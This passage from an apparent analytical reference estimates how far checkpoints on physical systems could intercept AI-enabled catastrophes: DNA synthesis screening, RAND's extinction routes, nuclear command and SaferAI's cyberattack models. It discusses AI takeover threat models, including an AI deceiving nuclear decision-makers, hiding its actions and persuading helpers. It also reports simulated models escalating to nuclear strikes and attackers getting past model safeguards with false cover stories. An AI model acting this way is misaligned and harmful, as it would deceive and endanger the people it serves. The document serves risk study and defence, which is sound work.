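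This turns a question about biology into a boundary-enforceable property, because a program can check a signature without knowing what the sequence does. An approved list would also block pathogens that nobody has seen. Suppliers today use something closer to a list of forbidden sequences, which blocks only what somebody has thought to include. Dalrymple and colleagues' synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens has the same limitation.

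An approved list also blocks most new research. In the aptamer experiment described earlier, language models generated new DNA strands, which no existing list could have contained. Every such experiment would have to wait for the board, whose members would have to make the biological judgment that is no longer built into the machine. The gate would not stop a dangerous sequence that the board approved by mistake, or any sequence made on a machine without the lock. Dickson's worry about inspection also remains, because somebody has to trust the tamper sensors.

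Ammann, whose work at ARIA came up earlier, proposes a test that could judge new sequences without a board. It would compare every protein a virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pairing could let the virus into a cell. If none could, the virus cannot infect people. Because the test would not predict the course of a disease, the model would need to cover only a tiny patch of cell membrane, a far smaller task than the simulation of a body that Dickson has in mind.

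By design, the test may refuse a harmless sequence but should never pass a dangerous virus, and Ammann accepts that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies. It would block new viruses that are not on any list. It would miss harms that do not depend on a virus entering a human cell, such as toxins and crop diseases, as well as a virus whose proteins the model gets wrong. Ammann says her wider plan, which adds a store of antibodies and a monitoring system, is too hard for current technology.

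The main open question is whether anyone can build a model that never approves a dangerous virus but still approves enough sequences to be useful. Until someone does, Omohundro's list is the only one of these gates whose central check is clearly feasible with current software, and people still have to make the hard judgement.

### Screening in practice

Suppliers currently rely on screening without proofs. Gammack, who heads a company that screens its orders, describes the process in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. When an order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The gate therefore combines a program with a human judge.

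Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol, but Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win business from one that screens. Gammack wants Congress to require screening. His company would benefit if its competitors had to bear the same costs, but that doesn't make his account of the incentives wrong.

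Nobody seems to have published current figures for the share of suppliers that screen orders or the share of dangerous orders that the industry detects. The revised software's better test results on AI-designed proteins are encouraging, but they do not show how many suppliers use it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that many major companies screen voluntarily but some providers do not take part. It puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34 percent, so American rules alone would leave much of the industry uncovered.

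The most specific numbers are targets from *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organization, hopes that by 2030 more than 80 percent of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers will screen both orders and customers, and that 90 percent of providers will correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants genetic material to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain, which an approved list of the kind Omohundro describes would make difficult.

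A May 2025 executive order told the White House science office to add enforcement to the 2024 framework and to plan for screening outside federally funded research, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in an open letter urging Congress to require screening by law, The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported.

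On 5 November 2026, the US government issued a national screening policy. Federally funded researchers must now buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on *Science*. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days and don't cover existing benchtop synthesizers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must implement much of the policy, apparently without enough money.

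The policy does not cover buyers without federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close this gap with an existing text. One candidate is the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) reports that the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. The bill would exempt clearly harmless sequences from customer screening. It was still before the Senate in September.

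Foreign suppliers might adopt American screening rules without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that requirements for access to the American market could spread screening to other countries, because suppliers there want American customers. Hopkins also describes parallel initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. A supplier with only local customers, however, would have little reason to change because of American requirements.

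In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) wrote on 2 October that the federal standard would also change on 13 October from screening for resemblance to screening for function. Suppliers would then have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The government had promised guidance on how to do this but had not yet issued it.

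The new standard could catch more threats, but it is harder to apply. A program can determine whether two sequences resemble each other, but Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson think nobody can prove what an unfamiliar sequence does in a human body. A supplier can estimate the effect instead, but it will sometimes flag harmless orders and miss dangerous ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that one order in a million is dangerous and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless orders. Staff would then have to examine about 10,000 harmless orders for every dangerous one. That workload might tempt a supplier to make its screening less sensitive.

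### Novices with an AI adviser

In Chin's pathway a person does the laboratory work, so the danger from AI advice depends on how much it helps that person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous requests, so the trial measured the effect of advice with no gate on it.

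The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which 4 people (5.2 percent) achieved in the group with language models and 5 people (6.6 percent) achieved in the internet group. This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial could not measure the effect precisely, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Its members also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an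 analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The Decoder reports that AI systems outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. But Hong and colleagues ran their trial because good answers may not translate into practical skill. Their participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

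The trial mainly affects how much weight this scenario gets in the estimate of the gateable share. If AI advice helps novices only slightly, this pathway contributes less to the total risk from AI. The trial did not measure the interception rate, because participants chose their materials from an inventory that the organizers provided, so no supplier could refuse an order. A novice outside the trial would need to obtain the materials, and a gate at the synthesizer could stop him there even if no gate had blocked the AI's advice.

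### A range for the interception rate

A rough estimate needs three quantities. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen, d the probability that a screening supplier recognizes a dangerous order, and s the probability that an actor whom the gate stops finds an ungated route and does equally well there. The interception rate is then

r = c × d × (1 − s).

Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 suggest c = 0.8 and d = 0.9, assuming that every supplier is equally likely to receive the order and that the share of providers that pass a test equals the probability of detection. If no one switches to another route, r is 72 percent. Even that is below the invented 80 percent in the earlier table, and the industry has not yet reached these targets.

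No published data give a value for s, so the values here are guesses. A novice who depends on an AI adviser may have trouble finding another route and making it work. If s is 0.3 for such a person, the gate removes about 50 percent of the risk. An experienced group with money and time has more options, and if its s is 0.9, the gate removes only about 7 percent. A reasonable range for this scenario is therefore 7 to 50 percent if the 2030 targets are met, and probably less today. This range includes only the effect of the synthesis gate, because most of the other gates in Tegmark and Omohundro's chain have easy substitutes.

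Substitution (s) affects the result most. If only 60 percent of suppliers screened, the rate for the novice would fall from 50 to 38 percent, but raising s from 0.3 to 0.9 would cut it from 50 to 7 percent. Better detection software cannot offset high substitution, because even perfect detection would lift the experienced group's rate only from 7 to 8 percent. A law that covered every supplier and every machine would help more, since it would both raise c and lower s. Monrad and colleagues also want policies that leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through, which could lower s even before every supplier screens.

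## Nuclear war and geoengineering in RAND's extinction study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the American research organization RAND, examines three routes to human extinction: pathogens, nuclear war and geoengineering (the deliberate alteration of the climate). Nuclear war and geoengineering both depend on large physical systems that governments or companies already control, so they look like promising places for a gate.

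Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might exploit each of three threats commonly regarded as existential. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Societal collapse alone did not count as extinction.

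### Three routes and four capabilities

The hypothesis held for nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, it could not target everyone directly or irradiate all the usable farmland. Fires in the most fuel-dense places would still produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population.

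Pathogens came closer to being an extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be close to 100 percent lethal, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, reports that the team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

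Geoengineering was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles, but industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and some last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of such gases, less than the mass of plastic the world produces in a year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The study calls this a true extinction threat, but according to The Sociable, it also says it is unclear how AI would help bring it about.

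The routes can also be combined. In the study's account, nuclear weapons cannot cause extinction alone, but a less lethal pathogen might be enough if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the places where people survived.

The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

- It has the objective of causing extinction.
- It controls the key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
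- It can persuade people to help and can hide what it is doing.
- It can keep operating after the humans who maintain it are gone.

Reliably denying an AI any one of these four would remove all the risk in the model, as with the six conditions in Barrett and Baum's fault tree. Action gates mainly affect control of physical systems, but people can operate those systems on the AI's behalf. For the pathogen route, according to the study, an AI would need either human assistance or generally capable robots, and a gate on robots wouldn't stop people from helping. A gate on physical systems denies the AI control only if it also checks commands from people.

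### Launch orders, warning data and advice

The study considers three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government could deliberately put AI into the decision chain, an AI could deceive the people in that chain, or it could take control without authorization, most likely through computer networks. What a gate could do depends on what the AI passes to the rest of the system, which may be a launch order, warning data or advice to a commander.

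A launch order meets the mediation and decidability conditions about as well as any action could. It is a discrete command with severe consequences, and a checker can determine whether it is validly authorized without judging whether war is wise. But a 2022 American policy already imposes such a gate by requiring a human to take part in every decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, a Bulgarian summary of an article by Erin Dumbacher in *Foreign Affairs*. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* reports that China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

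A gateable share should include only the risk that a new gate would remove. If a human already has to approve every launch, a software check on machine-generated launch orders adds protection only where somebody has bypassed or abolished the human check. Hackers might bypass it, or a government might abolish it, and the agreements against abolishing it are weak. *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, an article from the Russian outlet Pravda.Ru about talks planned for November 2026, reports that no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 UN resolution calling for exclusive human control, because they considered the wording vague.

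The Soviet Union partly automated its launch decision. In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe Perimeter, a system that operators could switch on in a crisis. It would launch the Soviet arsenal more or less automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, although a small number of people remained involved. Losing contact was therefore one of the conditions for launch, whereas an ordinary action gate refuses when a required message is missing.

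Some strategists want something similar today. RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian summary of an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, reports that new missiles may cut decision time to three minutes. Advocates of an automated system say it deters attackers by making retaliation certain even if an attack destroys part of the chain of command. Orlando disagrees, but their argument explains why armed forces might resist additional gates. Wrongly blocking a test missile does little harm, but a gate that might wrongly block retaliation could weaken deterrence.

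False warning data would pass through the human check, because the person who authorizes a launch relies on sensors and analysts to detect an attack. If the sensors or analysts report an attack that isn't happening, that person may give a properly authenticated order, and the locks on the weapons will release as designed.

False alarms nearly started a nuclear war without AI. Orlando describes an October 1960 warning from a radar station in Greenland that put the probability of a Soviet attack at 99.9 percent. The radar had detected the rising moon. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to tell his superiors, who would almost certainly have ordered a launch. He didn't tell them, because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles.

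A gate could require signed data, as in Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme for prescriptions. That would stop an AI from inserting a report under a false name, but it would not have caught either of these errors, since the reports came from genuine equipment. A rule that two independent sensors must agree would be more likely to catch such errors and is just as easy to enforce. It would help less if a single AI model interpreted the data from both sensors, because one mistake could produce two matching alarms.

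Pravda.Ru also mentions a proposal to require human operators and to put "data diodes", devices that let information travel in only one direction, between intelligence systems and command centres. A diode is a good barrier against commands sent the wrong way, but it would not stop a false warning, which travels in the permitted direction.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US military is increasingly using AI to predict when an enemy is about to launch and to find assets it could disable first. A false prediction could prompt a pre-emptive conventional strike, which rules requiring a human in the loop for nuclear launches would not cover. Dumbacher therefore wants humans to control early warning as well as the final decision.

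Persuasion is the hardest of these channels to gate. The RAND team distinguishes "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated technical signals, from "soft" disinformation, meaning messages about an adversary that convince leaders a strike is necessary. Dumbacher's example is a fake video that makes a leader believe an enemy is about to attack. A gate could check where the video came from, but it would pass an authentic video with a misleading explanation. The case of the minister and her memo raises the same problem, but here the leader has less time to seek a second opinion.

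AI advisers may also be too willing to recommend escalation. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* describes a King's College London study in which three language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played out nuclear crises. The 95 percent refers to games with nuclear signalling, which includes threats, but Claude Sonnet 4 also launched tactical nuclear strikes in 86 percent of its games and GPT-5.2 did so in 79 percent. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it had a deadline.

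These results are worrying, but the models in the simulations made the decisions themselves. The simulations did not measure how often a human commander would follow a model's advice, and the developers had released newer models by October 2026. A gate could forbid an AI adviser from recommending nuclear use, and a second model could check for such recommendations fairly well. It would be harder to stop the adviser from describing every other option as hopeless.

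Maas and colleagues identify six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. The table below lists them and adds this reference's own assessment of gates.

| How AI raises the risk | What a gate could check |
|---|---|
| It makes launch or targeting decisions | The order and its authorization |
| It speeds up conflict, so humans have less time to decide | Nothing, because speed is not a separate action |
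| It runs supporting systems, such as electricity grids | Single commands, but rarely their effect on nuclear forces |
| It distorts the information that leaders receive | The origin of a message, but not its meaning |
| It helps attackers break into nuclear command systems | Network requests, if the attacker's AI has a gate or the target does |
| It threatens the balance between nuclear powers, for example by tracking submarines | The movements of a drone, but not the fear they cause |

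The RAND study also points out that AI may not need to be deployed. A government that merely believes a rival's AI can find its submarines may rush a decision in a crisis. In that case, an action gate has no AI action to check.

### A gate on the AI or on the chemical industry

To heat the planet the way the RAND team describes, someone would have to manufacture, store and release the gases, and hide all this from other people. The Sociable describes a version in which an AI builds up a stockpile and then releases all of it.

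Companies control manufacturing, and their regulators have some idea of the quantities, at least for fluorinated gases, which include some of the most potent and long-lived greenhouse gases. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects data from significant producers and consumers. Control over release is weaker. Inside Climate News' *How a Successful EPA Effort to Reduce Climate-Warming ‘Immortal’ Chemicals Stalled* reported in 2022 that the EPA still did not regulate the three long-lived gases it had declared a danger to public health and welfare in 2009, though Europe and Japan had gone further. Internationally, RAND's *Manipulating the Climate* found no real consensus on who should use geoengineering, when, or how.

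A gate around the AI would check purchase orders, production schedules and emails to plant managers. Each might be an ordinary part of running a chemical business, and the harm comes from the total. A gate on the industry would count the total tonnage and, like a gate at the DNA synthesizer, would apply whether a person or an AI placed the order. Its rule would be boundary-enforceable, like Ray's daily cap on transfers.

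The quantity also makes substitution difficult. Suppose an actor wants 300 million tonnes in ten years. If a large plant can make 100,000 tonnes a year (an invented figure), he needs 300 plants. A secret laboratory can replace a commercial DNA supplier but not 300 chemical plants, which inspectors would have a decade to notice. The industry is therefore the better place for the gate.

A cap works only if the production figures are true. An AI that ran the plants could falsify them, so inspectors would need an independent measurement. Atmospheric monitoring provides one, but only after the gas has escaped. *China-based emissions of three potent climate-warming greenhouse gases spiked in past decade* (Dwortzan, 2024) identifies aluminium production in western China as a major source of two such gases, which suggests that unusual emissions can be linked to an industry and a region. But those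 emissions had been rising for years, and nobody can recover a gas that persists in the air for centuries. Apart from leaks, a hidden stockpile would not show up in the air until its release. The gate therefore has to rely on inspections of factories and storage sites, with atmospheric measurements as a backup.

Geoengineering is thus probably the easiest of the three routes for action gates to intercept, but this may matter little for the share of AI risk that gates could intercept overall. The RAND team could not say how AI would be instrumental in geoengineering, and a scenario to which AI contributes almost nothing should get little weight in an estimate of AI risk.

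### Does an AI need a fast way to kill everyone?

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, objects to the study's design. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, it argues that the RAND team had no reason to assume a very capable AI would limit itself to three methods, and that the team overlooked the usual way to defeat a population, which is to force it to surrender. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The Observatory calculates that the invader had to kill only about 0.01 percent of the inhabitants to gain control.

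An AI that had gained control over humanity could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It would not need a pathogen that kills everyone within months, or enough warheads to reach every village. The Observatory suggests the AI could manipulate people through the media, or steal money and use it to hire them.

A reader commented below the article that this unfairly changes the criteria. The reader argued that RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could cause extinction and that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for a concrete strategy as a counterexample. The Observatory's side replied that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, as past genocides show, and that an AI in control would have no reason to hurry.

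The reply successfully defends what the team set out to do, which was to examine three mechanisms and report what each would require. It does not justify Vermeer's broader statement that it would be very hard for AI to get rid of us all, because that depends on routes the study left out. But the Dutch example is weaker than the Observatory suggests, because the Netherlands surrendered to an army that could occupy it, other countries fought on, and the occupation ended after five years. An AI would need some equivalent of that army and would have to keep control everywhere.

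The dispute affects where gates would have to be placed. If killing comes first, the launch system, the DNA synthesizer and the chemical plant are sensible places. If the AI takes control first, it or its human allies may already hold these gates by the time anyone tries to misuse the equipment. Gates would then have to cover the earlier actions by which an AI takes power, which the sudden-takeover scenarios describe.

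### How the endpoint changes the answer

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use AI "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Whether nuclear war belongs in the calculation depends on which definition is used.

Maas and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions within minutes to several years, which is a low threshold. Nuclear war easily exceeds it. They cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the targeted countries alone. They also examined swarms of autonomous weapons, which would probably not reach the threshold in the near future because armies could not obtain enough of them.

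*A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, a chapter on geoengineering, uses a stricter definition, requiring both the loss of 10 to 25 percent of the world's population and the disruption of critical global systems. Ten percent is now more than 800 million people, so 285 million deaths would fall short. Famine could make up the difference. Maas and colleagues cite work suggesting that even a limited exchange could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation, though scientists dispute the nuclear winter models behind such figures.

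An estimate that counts only extinction would exclude nuclear war on its own. According to the Observatory, the RAND study treated two of its three nuclear pathways as serious risks and excluded them as existential threats only because a single nuclear winter was unlikely to kill everyone. At a RAND panel that The Debrief reported on, a researcher named Geist agreed about today's weapons but added that a country could apparently build an arsenal capable of causing extinction if it wanted to. The study also warns that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. An extinction estimate should therefore give some weight to nuclear war as a contributing cause.

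The following example uses invented numbers and treats these three routes as all of the risk. It applies the same interception rates to both endpoints.

| Route | Interception rate | Weight if any catastrophe counts | Weight if only extinction counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Pathogens | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Geoengineering | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Effective share | | 22.5% | 42.5% |

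The share nearly doubles although no gate has improved. Much of the increase comes from geoengineering, where the role of AI is least clear. If all the extinction risk came from pathogens, the share would be 30 percent.

Limiting the estimate to extinction would probably change the interception rates too. The RAND team concluded that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. A false alarm like the one in 1983 could start a war that nobody wanted and kill hundreds of millions of people, but extinction would take an actor who intends it and keeps pursuing it after society has collapsed. The estimate would therefore leave out accidents, for which gates work best, and still include adversaries who look for a way around the gates.

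Such an adversary can also switch between rows of the table. If inspectors close the chemical plants to him, he can turn to pathogens, in which case the 0.8 for geoengineering overstates what the gate achieves. If pathogens already offered him the better chance, even a perfect gate on the chemical industry would not reduce the risk from him.

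## AI-enabled cyberattacks in SaferAI's nine risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, first without AI and then with it. The study, led by the AI risk management organization SaferAI, divides each attack into steps and estimates how likely each step is to succeed. Analysts can make such estimates because criminals attack computer networks often, whereas nobody has comparable records for nuclear war or engineered pandemics. The paper does not examine action gates, but one can add a gate to any step and calculate how it changes the result.

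### Nine scenarios and four factors

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. The attackers range from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 to the top cyber unit of a leading state. The amateur uses deceptive emails to redirect invoice payments. Small criminal groups steal data for extortion or sell stolen login details, and larger ones overload a bank's website. Two scenarios involve ransomware, which encrypts a company's files until it pays; one targets a small company and the other a large one. Two more involve sabotage of electricity networks, one small and one large. In the last, a state steals designs from a weapons manufacturer.

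Murray and colleagues chose scenarios that were realistic, had mostly happened before and seemed likely to get worse with AI. For each, they estimated the expected economic damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

SaferAI estimated an attack's probability of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. The team kept the tactics whose failure would ruin the attack and assumed that the attacker must succeed at all of them. Each tactic's probability of success is conditional on the previous one succeeding, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

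The effect of AI is harder to estimate. The team used two sets of test problems for AI systems, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws. The team asked experts to estimate each factor for attackers who had an AI that could solve a particular task and every easier one.

Nine human experts did this for one scenario, ransomware against small companies, in a two-round Delphi study. In such a study, experts make separate estimates, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They had to make 50 such estimates each per round, which helps explain why only 9 of the 43 experts the team approached agreed to take part.

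For the other eight scenarios, the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, including a malware analyst and a network defence specialist. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The team also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare their estimates with those of the human experts. The simulated probabilities differed from the human ones by 6 percent on average. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70 percent lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total damage could differ more than tenfold.

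Finally, the team combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. The spread of results over many runs shows how uncertain the total is.

### What AI changed

In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The risk from email fraud by amateurs increased most, because AI could already write personalized messages and gather information about the victims. Which of the four factors contributed most to the increase varied between scenarios.

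The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the estimated risk fell. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates without AI, which lowered the average for purely statistical reasons. The decrease is therefore only weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less dangerous.

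The study doesn't identify a single step that most needs a gate, because the uplift from AI at each step varied between scenarios. Its summary lists three tactics with the most uplift: execution (running malicious code), impact (doing the final damage) and initial access (getting in). The detailed results add two more, moving between computers and gaining administrator rights. In some scenarios, the estimated chance of getting in fell with AI.

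Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage. For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' 90 percent range for annual damage with AI runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion. This uncertainty matters less for a gate's interception rate, because if the factors multiply, a gate that halves the probability of success also halves the damage, whether the total is $9 million or $1.7 billion.

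The uncertainty matters much more for the scenario weight, which the study cannot provide anyway. The study measures harm in dollars, does not model rare extreme losses separately, and leaves out entirely new kinds of attack. Even in the scenario with the large electricity network, about a million customers lose power, and the attacker limits the damage to avoid provoking retaliation. None of the nine scenarios is a catastrophe as defined here, although a catastrophic cyberattack would probably involve many of the same steps.

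### Adding a gate to the ransomware model

The model for small companies assumes that, without AI, 10 criminal groups would each attempt 200 attacks a year. Each attempt has a 6.4 percent chance of success, and each success causes about $0.8 million in damage, for a total of about $102 million a year. Some of these inputs are little more than educated guesses. For example, the team arrived at 10 groups by starting with about 700 that rent ransomware from its developers, then estimating in turn how many are the right size, target small companies, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through a flaw in exposed software.

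The table lists the published probabilities for the main steps. The rules in the last column are this reference's own suggestions for gates on the victim's equipment.

| Step | Chance of success without AI | A rule that a gate could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | Accept connections only from registered devices |
| Run malicious code | 50% | Run only approved programs |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | Require a second person to approve new rights |
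| Move between computers | 65% | Block connections between separate parts of the network |
| Collect valuable files | 90% | Limit how many files an account may read in an hour |
| Stay in contact with the malicious code | 90% | Allow outgoing traffic only to listed addresses |
| Encrypt files and disrupt the business | 80% | Refuse to delete or overwrite recent backups |

These seven probabilities multiply to 8.8 percent. The overall figure of 6.4 percent implies that attackers get through the two remaining steps, exploring the network and sending the data out, about 72 percent of the time.

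The following calculation is also this reference's own. Suppose a gate blocks half of the attempts that would otherwise get into the network. The chance of getting in falls from 60 to 30 percent, the overall chance of success from 6.4 to 3.2 percent, and the annual damage from $102 million to $51 million. Blocking half of the otherwise successful attempts at any other step would have the same effect, because an attack must succeed at every step. But if each group responds by making 400 attempts a year instead of 200, the number of successful attacks returns to 128, the same as without the gate.

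The groups could double their attempts, but that is not the most likely response. Murray and colleagues estimated that ten people could realistically manage about 150 attempts a year. Two other methods gave 350 and 400, and they settled on 200. With AI that solves every benchmark task, the simulated experts' most likely figure was about 250, with an upper bound of about 710. The simulated experts thought that more attempts would also increase the risk of detection.

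The gate's position matters because it determines how much labour a blocked attempt uses up. In the team's rough breakdown, half of all attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is 4.25 days. If a gate at the entrance stops half of the attempts after one day each, the average falls to about 2.6 days. The same people can then make 324 attempts a year, so the number of successful attacks falls by only 19 percent instead of 50.

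A gate at the encryption step would stop attackers after they had done most of the work, so a retry would take as much labour as the first attempt. If attackers put in the same total labour as before, successful attacks would fall by nearly the full 50 percent. But they would already have copied the data and could still demand money by threatening to publish it. According to Murray and colleagues, one well-known gang, Cl0p, increasingly relies on data theft alone.

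A gate on ransom payments would act even later. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of the $815,000 average damage per attack. The ransom accounts for the other $165,000, an average that includes victims who refuse to pay. Blocking payments would therefore prevent about 20 percent of the damage from each attack, and might also deter some attacks by making them less profitable.

A gate reduces risk even less when a saboteur can make many attempts and a single success would be a catastrophe. The same probabilities of success per attempt, 6.4 percent without the gate and 3.2 percent with it, serve here only as an illustration. The gate lowers the chance of at least one success from 48 to 28 percent over ten independent attempts, but only from 99.9 to 96 percent over a hundred. Halving the success rate therefore helps a lot against a saboteur who reveals himself on the first try, but very little against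 one who can keep trying.

### The routes the models leave out

Murray and colleagues acknowledge they simplified the models by leaving out multiple attack paths. Each model is therefore close to a single minimal cut set, so a perfect gate on any necessary step would appear to remove all the risk. The models also assume that defenders do not adapt, although Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders do.

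The missing responses could be added because the models are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which quantities depend on which others, with probabilities attached. In SaferAI's networks, AI capability affects the number of attempts and the chance of success. Modeling a gate would mean adding it to the diagram with one arrow to the chance of success and another, representing the attackers' reaction, to the number of attempts.

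Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend Bayesian networks for the related task of deciding when the cyber risk from an AI system has become intolerable. They reviewed AI companies' published thresholds and found that most describe what a model can do. OpenAI's "Critical" level, for example, applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Magic, a smaller developer, included a tenfold reduction in the cost of finding such flaws among its thresholds. Meta instead started from harmful outcomes, such as widespread fraud, and worked back to the capabilities they require.

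According to Jackson and colleagues, many thresholds rely on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to empirical evidence. A Bayesian network can combine several kinds of evidence, show how uncertain the result is and be updated with new information. Jackson and colleagues demonstrate the approach for phishing but do not propose a specific threshold.

A threshold based only on capability cannot reflect a gate's effect, because a model that can break into a power company has that capability whether or not the company has a gate. Expected harm falls if the gate works, so a developer or regulator who used it as the threshold could compare a gate with other safeguards, provided that the network included the attackers' reactions.

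### Where to put the gate

A gate against AI-enabled cyberattacks could be placed at the AI provider, in the attacker's own software or on the target's equipment, and its location determines which attackers it can stop.

One gate at the provider could cover every customer whose agent runs on the provider's computers. Two cases that Jackson and colleagues take from reports by Anthropic, an AI developer, suggest that many actions might pass through it. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to attack 17 organizations within a month. Later that year, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI for 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

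The first attacker had given the agent a false cover story, which shows how hard it is to judge intent. A security company testing its client's network takes many of the same steps as a criminal. A gate could avoid judging intent by requiring a signed statement from the owner of every network the agent contacts, much as Salfeld-Nebgen's gate requires evidence before a prescription. A program can check such a signature, and a cover story would not replace it. But this only works if all the agent's traffic passes through the provider. The criminal worked from his own computer, and a provider that sends text to such a computer cannot control what the computer does with it.

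The provider's gate also does nothing about attackers who run their own models. Murray and colleagues assume throughout that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they get around the safeguards or because they modify a model that anyone can download. They suggest that a later version could include the probability of obtaining such access as a multiplier. They left it out because recent reports indicated that determined attackers could get around the safeguards on even the best models. In effect, they assume that the provider's safeguards intercept no attacks.

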